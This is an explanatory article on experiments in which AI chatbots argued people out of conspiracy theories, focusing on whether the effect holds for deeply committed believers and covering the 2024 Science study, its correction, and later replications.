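# AI debunking dialogues and deeply committed conspiracy believers

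## Why were committed believers expected to resist evidence, and how was this tested?

A conspiracy theory explains an important event as the secret work of powerful people with bad intentions. Well-known examples are the theories that the CIA killed President Kennedy and that US officials arranged the attacks of September 11, 2001. Such beliefs are common (by some estimates, half of the US population holds them), and psychologists have often treated them as a standard example of beliefs that evidence can't change.

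A leading explanation of conspiracy belief implies that facts should not change the minds of committed believers. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in *Science* in September 2024, reported that evidence could weaken their belief. The researchers recruited more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and had most of them argue about it for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model made by OpenAI. Belief fell by about a fifth on average. It also fell, though by less, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

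### Beliefs that meet a need

That explanation, the needs-based account, focuses on the psychological needs a conspiracy theory serves. Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka (2017), in *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories*, reviewed the research and grouped people's motives into three kinds. Epistemic motives concern understanding: people want to know what caused large events, dislike uncertainty, and want to protect what they already believe. Existential motives concern safety and control. Someone who feels powerless may regain a little power by rejecting the official story in favor of another. Social motives concern the standing of oneself and one's group, which a conspiracy theory can protect by blaming failures on hidden enemies.

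Their evidence is both correlational and experimental. Conspiracy belief is higher among people who feel anxious or powerless, and among those on the losing side in politics. In experiments, it rose when people felt unable to control outcomes and fell when researchers affirmed their sense of control. Other psychologists also point to a wish to be special, since believers can feel they are among the few who see through the official version. For example, in *The relation of individual and collective narcissism and belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, grandiose narcissism was associated with belief in pandemic conspiracies only among people with a strong need for uniqueness.

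Douglas and colleagues found little evidence that conspiracy theories satisfy the needs that draw people to them, calling the theories "more appealing than satisfying." In several experiments, exposure to a conspiracy theory left people feeling less in control. But the participants were students and survey panelists who mostly didn't believe conspiracy theories. The researchers suggested that the people who might benefit from the beliefs are those who are already alienated from society, or who belong to communities like the 9/11 Truth movement, where the conspiracy theory is the shared position.

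Costello and colleagues, who doubt this account, explain how a motive for adopting a belief could also lead someone to resist evidence against it. If a theory gives someone control, certainty or a place in a group, giving up the theory means giving up those things too. The believer therefore has a reason to protect it, and can do so through motivated reasoning, which here means ignoring the evidence against it. Believers who get more from a theory have more to lose, so facts should be least persuasive to the people most attached to their theory. Costello and colleagues put this implication very strongly, saying that changing such people's minds with facts "should be virtually impossible" unless something first changes their psychology or identity. A defender of the account could make the weaker claim that evidence moves committed believers less than it moves others.

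The legal scholars Sunstein and Vermeule (2009), in *Conspiracy Theories*, were similarly pessimistic, but for a different reason. They argued that the structure of conspiracy theories makes them "self-sealing". If a theory says that powerful agents can hide the truth, believers can interpret any denial as more hiding. One of their examples is American Airlines Flight 77, which hijackers crashed into the Pentagon. Some conspiracists came to accept that a plane had hit the building, and concluded that the government must have planted the no-plane theory to make the other 9/11 theories look foolish.

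Sunstein and Vermeule mostly blamed conspiracy beliefs on a "crippled epistemology" rather than on illness or irrationality. By this they meant that believers know few relevant things and get them from a narrow circle of sources. This is somewhat at odds with the needs-based account, since more information could in principle fix a shortage of it. They saw the messenger as the obstacle, because believers discount anything that comes from the government or its allies. Their much-disputed proposal was therefore that government agents should enter extremist groups, openly or anonymously, and raise doubts from inside.

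(They limited the argument to theories that are false, harmful and unjustified. The philosopher Coady (2018), in *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, objects that it depends on an equivocation over what "conspiracy theory" means. Real conspiracies do occur, and the CIA did give people LSD in the 1950s under Project MKULTRA. An experiment that lets people name their own theory will pick up a few true ones; in the 2024 experiment they made up 1.2% of cases.)

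Without intervention, conspiracy beliefs tend to be stable. *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?*, a study from New Zealand, cites earlier research that surveyed the same people monthly for seven months and found an intraclass correlation of 0.91, meaning that about nine-tenths of the variation in belief was between people and only a tenth was within the same person over time. One would expect this stability if the beliefs met a lasting need, but also if believers hardly ever encountered a good counterargument.

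### The rival hypothesis: corrections were too generic

Costello and colleagues thought believers' apparent resistance was more likely due to a lack of the right counterarguments. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, much of it wrong or misread, and can out-argue a skeptic who has never heard a particular claim. People can also believe the same theory for different reasons, so a fact-check written for everybody will miss much of what convinced any one reader. A reader who remains unconvinced will then seem to be resisting evidence. In MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024), a press release about the experiment, Costello said that "much of the time, people just didn't have the right information."

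Earlier attempts to reduce conspiracy belief had achieved little. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, a meta-analysis, pooled 273 effect sizes from 56 samples totaling 27,996 people. The average effect was g = 0.16, meaning that treated and untreated groups differed by 0.16 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of people's scores). On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, that is about 3 points.

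It is unclear how far that small number applies to believers. Costello and colleagues point out that much of this research was not designed to talk believers out of a belief. Some experiments tried to build resistance to conspiracy theories in general, and others showed arguments against one theory to randomly selected online workers, whether or not they believed it. The meta-analysis also rated 82% of the studies at high risk of bias. It does give a hint of support for the rival hypothesis, because interventions that combined several recommended features, including fact-checking the claims and tailoring the content to specific beliefs, could exceed g = 0.3.

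Language models made it practical to tailor corrections much more closely to each person. A model is trained on material about almost any conspiracy theory, and it can respond to the specific reasons a person gives for believing one. If earlier corrections failed because they lacked specific evidence, a model that supplied it should reduce belief, even among committed believers. If those believers held their beliefs because the beliefs met needs, the model should not change their minds. A smaller effect among committed believers would be harder to interpret, because people who care a lot about a theory may also know more arguments for it than a short conversation can cover.

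### The 2024 experiment, step by step

Costello and colleagues ran the experiment on Americans from an online survey panel in January 2024 (Study 1) and again, in two batches, in February and March (Study 2). The sample sizes and effects below are the original 2024 figures; the authors posted a corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, in September 2026.

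1. Participants rated 15 popular conspiracy theories on a scale from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). The 15 come from a questionnaire called the Belief in Conspiracy Theories Inventory (BCTI), and a person's average across them measures their general conspiracism.
2. After an unrelated task, each participant described in their own words a conspiracy theory that they found credible. This is the focal conspiracy. On the next page they set out the evidence or events that had convinced them.
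3. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the answer into a single sentence, and the participant rated belief in that sentence from 0 to 100. This gave the starting belief.
4. The survey software assigned participants at random, 60% to a debunking dialogue and 40% to a control group.
5. Everyone then had three rounds of written conversation with the AI, and knew that it was an AI. For the debunking dialogue, the researchers gave the model the participant's theory, reasons and rating, and instructed it to persuade the participant that the theory was wrong. Its replies often ran to hundreds of words. The control group talked with the same model about the American medical system, about firefighters, or about whether cats or dogs are better.
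6. Participants rated the same one-sentence summary again, and then the 15 BCTI theories.
7. The researchers contacted them again after 10 days and after 2 months and repeated the ratings.

The analysis included only people who already believed a conspiracy theory. Of the 1,055 participants who completed the opening measures in Study 1, 72.2% qualified. Most of the others described no conspiracy theory, or described something that didn't count as one. A few rated their belief in their own theory below 50, or got an inaccurate summary of it from the AI.

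The 72.2% figure is high, and Costello and colleagues worried that the opening questionnaire had suggested conspiracy theories to participants. For Study 2, they dropped the questionnaire, defined "conspiracy theory" before asking for one, and disabled pasting so that participants couldn't submit answers written by a chatbot. After these changes, 64.6% named a theory they believed. Before the conversation, participants also rated how important the theory was to their personal beliefs or understanding of the world, from 0 to 8.

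The control group is needed because ratings can fall for reasons unrelated to the AI's arguments. The main one is regression to the mean. Everyone in the analysis had given a first rating in the upper half of the scale, and some had done so partly by chance, because they felt unusually credulous that day or clicked carelessly. Their second ratings would tend to be lower whatever happened in between. Writing out one's reasons might also change a rating. Participants were randomly assigned to a conversation, so these effects should be equal in both groups, and any extra fall in the debunking group can be attributed to the difference between the conversations.

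### What happened on average

That extra fall is the treatment effect: the difference in belief after the conversation between the debunking group and the control group, in points on the 0 to 100 scale, adjusted for starting belief. In simplified form, the researchers fitted the equation

belief after = a + b × (1 for a debunking dialogue, 0 for a control chat) + c × belief before

and b is the treatment effect. The adjustment removes any small difference in starting belief that random assignment happened to leave, and makes the estimate more precise.

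In Study 1, the debunking dialogue lowered belief in the focal conspiracy by 16.8 points more than the control chat did, with a 95% confidence interval of 13.8 to 19.7. This interval is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, and because it excludes zero, the effect is statistically significant. Smaller groups give wider intervals, so an estimate for a few very committed believers is less precise than the average over all participants.

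The effect was smaller in Study 2, at 12.3 points (interval 10.07 to 14.72), and about 11 points in a further sample from a supplier whose respondents pay less attention. Costello and colleagues also checked whether describing a theory had distorted the starting rating. For 303 people in Study 1, the focal conspiracy closely matched one of the 15 BCTI theories, which they had rated before writing anything. The effect measured on those ratings was 12.04 points.

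The "about 20%" in news coverage is the same results expressed relative to where people started, not the share of participants who gave up their theory. In Study 1, belief fell by 21.43% in the debunking group and 1.04% in the control group. In Study 2, it fell by 19.41% and 2.94%. At that rate, someone who began at 80 would end near 64, still on the believing side of the scale.

In Study 1, 27.4% of the people who talked with the debunking AI ended below the midpoint of 50, compared with 2.4% of controls. The rest of the debunking group, nearly three-quarters, stayed at or above it. MIT Sloan described those who fell below the midpoint as having "disavowed" the conspiracy, which overstates the result because a rating of 49 was enough to count.

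The standardized effect in Study 1 was d = 1.15, much larger than the g = 0.16 of earlier interventions (both measures divide a difference by a standard deviation). Part of the gap arises because Costello and colleagues kept only people in the upper half of the scale. Their starting ratings were therefore close together, and the small standard deviation made d larger. The same 16.8-point effect would give a smaller d in a sample that included both believers and skeptics, so the effect in raw points is the safer figure to remember.

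The change also lasted, at least among the people who came back. Between the end of the conversation and the two-month follow-up in Study 1, average belief in the debunking group moved by 0.03 points, with an interval from −2.24 to 2.31. To account for dropouts, Costello and colleagues assumed that the 14% of participants who missed the follow-up had returned fully to their starting belief, and still found an effect of 12.7 points. But 14% was the dropout rate at the 10-day follow-up, and by two months nearly a third of the participants had gone. If all of them had reverted, an effect of 16.8 points would shrink to about 11. Nothing suggests that so many did, since those who left the debunking group and those who stayed had started with similar levels of belief.

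## How much did belief fall among the most committed participants?

These averages cover everyone who believed a conspiracy theory, including many who can't have been very attached to it. Someone can be nearly certain that Lee Harvey Oswald didn't act alone and still rarely think about it. Participants in Study 2 began quite sure of their theory, at about 81 out of 100, but their average rating of its importance was between 3 and 4 out of 8, just below the middle of the scale.

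Among participants who gave the top rating for importance, the debunking dialogue lowered belief by 5.84 points, about half the Study 2 average. The confidence interval ran from 0.33 to 11.35 points, so the true effect for this group could be close to zero or close to the average. These effects and all those below are the original 2024 figures.

### Three measures of commitment

Costello and colleagues used three measures of commitment: participants' initial belief in the focal conspiracy, its importance to them, and their general conspiracism. Each was measured before treatment and is a possible moderator, meaning that the size of the treatment effect may vary with it.

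Only participants in Study 2 rated importance, and only those in Study 1 filled in the questionnaire on general conspiracism, so the experiments can't show what happens with someone who scores high on both. The right comparison for the importance result is the Study 2 average of 12.3 points, and for the general conspiracism result it is the Study 1 average of 16.8.

| Measure | Asked in | Effect among the most committed (original, 2024) | Did the effect vary with the measure? |
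|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief (50 to 100) | Studies 1 and 2 | No separate figure | Yes, in a U-shape (p = .022) |
| Importance (0 to 8) | Study 2 | 5.84 points at the highest rating (0.33 to 11.35) | Yes, smaller at higher importance (p = .025) |
| General conspiracism (0 to 100) | Study 1 | 9.07 points at or above the 90th percentile (2.73 to 15.44) | Not significantly (p = .108) |

(A p-value is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if the effect didn't really vary. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below .05.)

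### Letting the effect bend

The simplest test of a moderator assumes a linear relationship, in which each extra point of importance changes the effect by the same amount. This assumption could hide a sharp drop, which a defender of the needs-based account would expect to find. For example, the dialogue might work about equally well on everyone up to a rating of 7 and fail completely at 8. Costello and colleagues used generalized additive models to look for such drops.

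A generalized additive model replaces the straight line with a smooth curve that takes its shape from the data. For importance, the researchers began with a model that in simplified form is

belief after = a + b × (1 for a debunking dialogue, 0 for a control chat) + s(belief before) + f(importance)

where s and f are curves. Final belief can rise or fall with importance in this model, but b is a single number, so the gap between the debunking group and the control group is the same at every rating. They then fitted a second model, in which each group has its own curve for importance. The gap between the two curves at a given rating is the treatment effect at that rating, and it can widen, narrow or disappear anywhere along the scale. The fitting procedure penalizes bends, so the curves don't follow every chance wiggle in the data. If the second model fits better than chance would explain,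 the effect depends on importance.

Letting the effect vary with importance improved the model's fit only slightly, raising the share of variation in final belief that it explained by 0.3 percentage points. Knowing how much people care about their theory therefore doesn't help much in predicting how strongly they will believe it afterward.

At the highest importance rating, the effect was smaller than average but above zero. The moderation test (p = .025) compares effects across levels of importance, while a separate test (p = .038) compares the effect at the highest rating with zero. Both could be significant if, for example, a dialogue lowered belief by 12 points for most people and by 6 for the most committed.

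The U-shape for starting belief is harder to interpret because Costello and colleagues don't say in words where the effect was largest. It was largest at the two ends if the curve shows the size of the effect, but largest in the middle if the curve shows the change in belief, where a fall is a negative number. So we can't tell from the U-shape alone whether belief fell more or less among the most certain believers than among others.

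The lack of a statistically significant result is weak evidence that general conspiracism makes no difference. Participants at or above the 90th percentile on this measure endorsed nearly all of the 15 theories in the questionnaire, and their belief fell by 9.07 points, a little over half the Study 1 average. This effect is reduced by about the same proportion as the one for importance. But Study 1 was the smaller study. A tenth of its 774 participants is only about 77 people, divided between the two groups, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

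### What a fall of 5.84 points amounts to

A believer who starts at 90 would drop to about 78 with the average Study 2 effect, and to about 84 with the effect at the highest importance rating. The actual final ratings would be slightly lower, because the control group's ratings also fell by a couple of points. On the scale participants used, 75 meant "probably true", so the person would still believe the theory in both cases. Even at the favorable end of the confidence interval for the highest importance rating, the final rating would be about 79.

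The average drop of 5.84 points could also reflect very different individual outcomes. Every highly committed believer may have softened by about 6 points, or one in ten may have dropped from 90 to about 32 while the rest didn't move. The difference would matter a lot to someone hoping to talk a relative out of a conspiracy theory.

The result is evidence against the strongest version of the needs-based account, but not strong evidence, because the lower bound is 0.33. It fits the weaker version, which predicts only that the effect will be smaller among committed believers.

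In Study 2, the debunking group rated their theories as significantly less important than the control group did, at 3.44 against 3.80 on average (p = .01). This was probably bad luck, since Costello and colleagues compared the groups on 25 characteristics, and about one should differ significantly by chance. It shouldn't distort the estimate for people who gave the highest importance rating, because that estimate compares debunking participants with controls who cared equally about their theories. It could make the estimated average effect in Study 2 slightly too large if people who care more about a theory tend to keep more of their belief whatever conversation they have.

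A theory's subject is a rougher indicator of commitment, because people are more likely to be invested in a current political dispute than in an old mystery. Belief fell by 10.61 points among people who thought the 2020 US presidential election was stolen, and by 11.79 points among those with a theory about COVID-19. The effect didn't differ significantly by subject (p = .21), and it was significant for 11 of the 12 most common types of theory.

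The theory's plausibility seems to have mattered more. GPT-4 Turbo rated the plausibility of the theories in Study 2, and belief in the least plausible, which were 30.3% of the total, fell by 16.28 points. For theories rated one step below "highly plausible", a mixture of true statements and fairly innocuous conspiracies, belief fell by 5.47 points, which was not significant. Among the few participants who had named a real conspiracy, belief rose by 6.51 points. The interval ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52, so this estimate alone is too imprecise to show whether belief rose or fell, but the difference from the effect on other theories was significant.

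### Why another method gives a larger figure

Costello and colleagues also estimated how the effect varied with many characteristics at once, using a causal forest, a machine-learning method that here grew 100,000 decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits a sample of participants by characteristics such as age or trust in AI, to separate people with large effects from people with small ones. The method then estimates the effect for a given person by comparing debunking and control participants who tend to end up in the same branches as that person.

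For people who called their theory "extremely important", the estimated falls ranged from 4.5 to 17.7 points, with a median of 9.7. The median is well above 5.84, but there are good reasons for the two methods to differ. The forest bases each person's estimate on all of their characteristics, so someone who cares intensely about a theory but also trusts AI can have a large estimated fall. It also uses data from similar people, including some who rated their theory as less important, which makes the estimates more stable but pulls an unusual group's estimates toward the overall average. The two results don't conflict, since 9.7 lies inside the interval around 5.84, which runs from 0.33 to 11.35.

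The same pull may explain the forest's results for general conspiracism. The forest's median estimate was 15.4 points for people at or above the 95th percentile, while the researchers found 9.07 points for those at or above the 90th.

The range of 4.5 to 17.7 shows how much the estimates differ from person to person. It is not a confidence interval, and each estimate has its own uncertainty. Costello and colleagues report that the estimates for subgroups across the whole sample ran from 6.56 to 20.54 points, and conclude from this that the dialogue reduced belief in every subgroup. That conclusion seems too strong, because a method that pulls estimates toward an average of 12 or more points will rarely produce a zero for a small group, even if the true effect in that group is zero. The two ranges also can't describe the same set of estimates, because 4.5 is below the reported minimum of 6.56.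 The researchers label the forest analysis post hoc, meaning they hadn't planned it in advance.

### Trust in AI and in institutions

Importance ranked fourth among the influences on the effect in the Study 2 forest, behind trust in institutions, trust in generative AI, and age. In Study 1, where participants did not rate importance, the top three were age, trust in generative AI, and general conspiracism.

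A separate regression tested many characteristics together, including political orientation, political extremism, religiosity, education and experience with AI. Only trust in generative AI and trust in institutions consistently predicted the size of the effect, which was larger for people with more of either kind of trust. Even so, the forest estimates for people with minimal trust in AI ranged from 6.7 to 13.6 points, with a median of 9.8, nearly the same as the median for people who called their theory extremely important.

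This is roughly what one would expect from Sunstein and Vermeule's argument about distrusted messengers. If the people who care most about a conspiracy theory also tend to distrust institutions and AI, some of the apparent effect of importance could be due to distrust.

The finding about institutional trust has a problem, though, because participants answered those questions after the conversation. Someone whom the AI had just persuaded that the government didn't arrange the September 11 attacks might well report more trust in government as a result, so the association could exist partly because persuasion increased trust. Trust in generative AI doesn't have this problem, because participants rated it beforehand.

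### A small sample without a control group

The extra sample of less attentive respondents came from the survey supplier Lucid. Of the 901 people who entered, only 211 passed the attention checks. About half of those didn't describe a genuine conspiracy theory, and a few more rated their belief in it below the midpoint, which left 101. All 101 had the debunking dialogue, and their belief fell by about 11 points from an average of about 88.

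Among the 37 participants who considered their theory highly important, belief fell by 6.53 points, with an interval from a fall of 13.83 to a rise of 0.77 (p = .079). The researchers call this extremely similar to their main result, and the two numbers are close. But there was no control group, so the 6.53 points include any regression to the mean. The result is compatible with the 5.84 points from Study 2 but adds little to it.

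The Lucid sample is a bit more informative about certainty. Among the 57 people whose belief started at 90 or above, it fell by 12.25 points, slightly more than in the sample as a whole. The lack of a control group limits this result too, but there is no sign that the most certain believers were harder to persuade. Belief did fall less among people who said the theory was important to them.

### The expression of concern and the correction

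In 2026, *Science* attached an editorial expression of concern to the paper. Journals use these notices, which are not retractions, to warn readers about possible problems while they investigate. The notice had appeared by June 13, when Sina covered it in a Chinese news report, *Science发文关切，数据出错但结论没变* (2026).

In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the publisher's summary of the notice, Phelan describes two faults that the researchers found when they investigated difficulties reproducing some of their numbers. The screening criteria in the manuscript didn't match those in the analysis code, and an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers sent *Science* a corrected analysis, redone from the raw data. They reported that its results matched the original ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

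The accepted 2024 manuscript contains some of the inconsistency. Costello and colleagues report 2,190 believers in the abstract, but in the methods they report 774 for Study 1 and 1,553 for Study 2, a total of 2,327. The numbers of men, women and others in Study 2 add up to only 1,407, which is 90.6% of 1,553. The same percentage of Study 2 participants said the AI had summarized their theory accurately, so the 1,553 probably includes people with inaccurate summaries, whom the researchers said they had excluded.

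Costello told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that none of the findings or conclusions would change, but he declined to give details during the journal's review. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said the episode shows why journals should rerun a paper's analysis from the authors' data and code before accepting it.

On September 29, 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data. After consistent screening, the data included 748 participants in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2. Of these 2,094 participants, 2,044 had rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The accompanying abstract still reports an average reduction of about 20% and an effect among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

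In 2024 the researchers said they had used robust standard errors, which allow for ratings being more spread out in one group than in the other, but the original code used ordinary ones. The correction also resolves this discrepancy, using ordinary standard errors for the headline results. The choice affects the width of the confidence intervals.

Searches up to early December 2026 found no published erratum or corrected estimate for people who gave the highest importance rating. The description of the data release gives no such estimate either, but refers readers to a fuller package on the research repository Zenodo for the detailed list of corrections and the replacement supplement. The 5.84-point figure is therefore still the original estimate.

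This matters more for committed believers than for the average participant. If the corrected estimate were more than 0.33 points lower and the interval stayed equally wide, the interval would include zero and the result would no longer be significant. The Study 1 average would have to drop by more than 13.8 points to lose significance. The authors' statement that significance was unchanged is reassuring, but the public summary doesn't list which results that statement covers. Even if a corrected figure of 5.4 were not significant, it would be nearly the same evidence as 5.84. Both would suggest a modest average effect that a single experiment measured imprecisely.

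## Have later experiments found the same for strongly held beliefs?

Later experiments have repeatedly found that a debunking dialogue lowers belief on average, though sometimes by much less than in 2024. There is less evidence about strongly held beliefs. Only one of the main follow-up experiments retested whether a theory's importance to the believer matters. The effect was again smaller among people who cared a lot about their theory, but this time the difference wasn't significant. Other experiments looked at how certain people were at the start, and their results conflict.

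Members of the original team ran most of these experiments. In *Just the Facts*, the closest repeat of the 2024 design, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) again let people name any conspiracy theory they believed. Three other papers cover more specific beliefs. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited people who believed conspiracy theories about Jews, to see whether prejudice protects a belief (*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*). Hopkins, Costello and colleagues studied a belief with strong party ties by recruiting Republicans who thought there had been fraud in the 2020 presidential election (*Dialogues on Democracy*). Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied theories about two shootings that had happened only days earlier (*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*).

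The treatment effects in the table compare the debunking dialogue with an AI chat about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

| Belief | Believers, all groups | Model | Treatment effect | Did it vary with strength of belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any theory (Costello and colleagues) | 903 | GPT-5.2 | 13.1 points | Smaller at high importance, but not significantly; no clear difference by starting belief |
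| Antisemitic theories (Rabb and colleagues) | 1,224 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.1 points | Smaller among the most conspiratorial quarter |
| 2020 election fraud (Hopkins and colleagues, second experiment) | 598 | GPT-4 Turbo | 4.4 points | No clear difference by starting belief |
| Attempt on Donald Trump (Costello and colleagues) | 472 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.0 points | No clear difference by starting belief |
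| Killing of Charlie Kirk (Costello and colleagues) | 1,042 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 points | Larger at higher starting belief |

### Importance, tested once more

Participants in the experiment with GPT-5.2 rated their theory's importance on the same 0 to 8 scale as in 2024. Costello and colleagues found that the dialogue lowered belief, relative to control, by 9.8 points among people who gave a rating of 6 or higher ("very" to "extremely" important) and by 14.7 points among everyone else.

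So the effect on people who cared a lot was about two-thirds of the effect on the others. In 2024, the effect at the highest importance rating, 8, was about half the average (all the 2024 effects here are the original figures). The two fractions aren't quite comparable, because the new group also includes people who answered 6 or 7.

The new difference could easily be chance (p = .112), and the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance. Their Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favored "importance makes no difference" by about four to one, which is mild evidence. But the confidence interval includes a reduction in the dialogue's effect of as much as 5.4 points for each standard deviation increase in importance. Since the 2024 difference was significant and the new one is in the same direction, the dialogue still seems more likely than not to work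 somewhat less well on people who care a lot.

The new data are more helpful on whether such people change their beliefs at all, which the 2024 interval left in some doubt. In another experiment in the same paper, 320 people with importance ratings of 6 to 8 talked to GPT-4 in one of seven versions of the dialogue that used evidence. Their belief fell by 8.03 points, with an interval from 5.77 to 10.30. No comparison group had an unrelated chat, so some of the fall could have happened anyway. However, belief in the control group of the GPT-5.2 experiment fell by only 1.4 points, and a much larger drift would be needed to explain a fall of 8 points.

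Costello and colleagues also asked participants how many of their friends and family agreed with the theory. On the needs-based account, people whose friends share a belief have more to lose by dropping it. Among the quarter of participants who reported the most agreement, belief still fell by 7.30 points relative to control (p = .001). Across the whole sample, the effect didn't vary significantly with the level of agreement.

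### Did the strongest election deniers move most?

In the abstract of *Dialogues on Democracy*, a January 2026 preprint on 1,802 Republicans, Hopkins and colleagues write that those with the strongest denialism at the start "experienced the largest decreases in denialism beliefs." This would be surprising, because the 2024 election was approaching and nearly nine in ten participants had voted for Trump in 2020, so many had a stake in the question. If the firmest deniers were the easiest to persuade, that would seriously undermine the needs-based account.

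The comparisons with control groups in the paper's supplement don't support that reading. There were two experiments. In the first, with 1,170 people, Hopkins and colleagues compared debunking dialogues with an AI that told participants they were wrong but had instructions not to argue from evidence. The second had 598 people and is more useful here, because it added a control group that talked about cats and dogs. (These add up to 1,768 rather than the 1,802 in the abstract.)

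Participants rated how likely it was that fraud had changed the outcome, and how confident they were in a summary of their own claim about the election. The confidence rating is the closest measure to belief in a focal conspiracy. Compared with a chat about pets, the debunking dialogue lowered the fraud rating by 3.56 points and the confidence rating by 4.43. Both effects were significant, but they were much smaller than the 10.61-point fall in belief found in 2024 among people who named the 2020 election as their theory. The reason for the difference isn't clear. Recruiting participants through Lucid doesn't seem to explain it, because belief also fell by about 11 points in the small 2024 sample from Lucid.

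Regression to the mean is a bigger problem when measuring the effect on the strongest deniers than when measuring the average effect, because it pulls the highest ratings down the most and the lowest ones up. Anyone who starts at 100 can't go any higher, so all of the random movement at that end is downward. The strongest believers will therefore usually show the largest drops, whatever the conversation was about.

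In the second experiment, control participants talked about cats and dogs. Among them, someone who had begun 20 points above another participant ended, on average, only about 16 points above. Strong deniers thus lost about 4 points more than people who started 20 points below them, without hearing any argument about the election. That difference is as large as the whole effect of the debunking dialogue. Hopkins and colleagues also note that scores tended to rise among people who started low and fall among those who started high, which is the pattern regression to the mean produces.

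Strong deniers can also lose more points because they start higher. If a good argument removes a tenth of whatever belief a person has, someone at 95 will lose 9.5 points and someone at 20 only 2. Unlike regression to the mean, this would be a real difference in the treatment effect, so it should still be visible when we compare debunking participants with controls who started at the same level.

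For each extra 10 points of starting belief, the estimated effect on belief that fraud changed the outcome was about half a point smaller, and the effect on confidence in people's own claims was about half a point larger. Neither difference was close to significant (p = .551 and p = .510). The first experiment tested four interactions with starting belief, and the only significant one pointed toward a smaller effect among strong deniers (p = .030).

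Hopkins and colleagues also divided participants into "die-hards" and others. In the second experiment, the die-hards moved a little more than the others on whether fraud had changed the outcome (4.09 points against 3.28) and less on their own claims (2.92 against 5.23). The table's labels for the less committed group are misaligned, so this comparison depends on its rows following the usual order. Either way, neither group consistently moved more. The results suggest that strong deniers moved about as much as weaker ones, and that neither group moved very much.

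That still counts against the idea that certainty alone makes people immune to evidence. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, too, the effect didn't vary significantly with how strongly people believed at the start (p = .559). But neither result shows whether the effect depends on how important the belief is to the person.

### Beliefs bound up with prejudice

The needs-based account seems to fit antisemitic theories especially well, because they blame a group's troubles on a hidden enemy. In January 2025, Rabb and colleagues asked 2,432 American adults to rate six such theories, including the theory that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. About half (1,224) rated at least one above the midpoint. These participants then explained, in their own words, the theory they had rated highest, which became their focal conspiracy.

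One group then had a debunking dialogue with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A second group talked with it about working from home. A third group had the same conversation about work, then read a message saying that an AI had identified their belief as a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous. The message gave no counterarguments but made the purpose of the experiment as obvious as the debunking dialogue did, so the researchers could check whether participants were lowering their ratings merely to please them.

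The dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the unrelated chat (interval 10.5 to 15.7) and by 9.26 points compared with the message (6.44 to 12.1). This implies that the message alone lowered belief by about 4 points. Some of the 13.1-point drop may therefore come from learning that other people disapprove of the belief, or from guessing what the researchers wanted, but most of it doesn't.

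This is a strong replication of the average effect, and the 13.1 points are close to the 2024 results. It is less clear how many participants were deeply committed. To qualify, they only had to rate one theory above 50, and just 266 rated Jews unfavorably. Rabb and colleagues didn't test whether the effect varied with importance, but they did test whether it varied with overall belief in the six theories and with attitudes toward Jews. They found that the dialogue was "somewhat less effective for the most conspiratorial and antisemitic participants."

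The evidence is better for attitudes toward Jews (p = .001) than for overall belief, where the effect seemed to weaken in the top quarter (p = .052). In the 2024 experiment, the estimated effect was also smaller among people with the highest general conspiracism, but not significantly. Together, these two borderline results are more persuasive than either alone, although the experiments measured different sets of theories.

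Among the 266 people who had rated Jews unfavorably, the dialogue also raised their rating of Jews by 7.33 points compared with the unrelated chat. If prejudice were simply driving the belief, one wouldn't expect factual arguments to change the prejudice. But a month later, the difference in attitudes between the same groups was no longer significant.

The effect on belief lasted better. About five weeks after the experiment, 896 of the 1,224 participants answered again, and Rabb and colleagues estimate that only 49% of the original effect remained. In the debunking group, average belief was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 right after it, and 70.3 at the follow-up, so about 80% of the group's initial drop remained. The estimated effect shrank more than that mostly because the control group's belief had also drifted down in the meantime. Regression to the mean can have a larger effect over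 five weeks than over a few minutes, because ratings made minutes apart will share the same mood and careless habits, while ratings made weeks apart may not.

### Theories only a few days old

If commitment builds up with time, a new theory should be easier to dislodge than an old one, but there is hardly any evidence to cite against a theory about a very recent event. Costello and colleagues tested this 3 to 11 days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump in July 2024, and again 6 to 8 days after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They gave Google's Gemini models a summary of what was known and asked them to argue from it.

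Of the 789 adults in the Trump experiment, 472 gave answers that GPT-4o classified as conspiratorial or possibly so. The dialogue lowered their belief by 6.95 points more than a chat about pets did (d = 0.38). In the Kirk experiment, with 1,042 believers, the effect was 7.48 points (d = 0.37). Participants in a third group read a list of 15 facts about the event, and the dialogue beat that as well, by 5.60 points for Trump and 6.48 for Kirk. (In 34 conversations, the model wrongly denied that anyone had murdered Kirk. Leaving those out made little difference.)

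Starting belief made no detectable difference in the Trump experiment (p = .66). In the Kirk experiment, the effect was about 1.6 points larger for each extra 10 points of starting belief (p = .035). The Kirk result is the best evidence so far that people who are more certain change their beliefs more. Regression to the mean can't easily explain it, because the test accounts for the control groups.

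However, this might be because the less convinced participants had little belief to lose. The 2024 experiment excluded anyone who rated their theory below 50, while these two experiments selected people by what they wrote. In the Trump experiment, participants whose answers GPT-4o labeled "maybe" were undecided, putting the chance of a cover-up at 48.5 on average. The Kirk result may therefore reflect only a difference between the unsure and the convinced, not one between the convinced and the very convinced.

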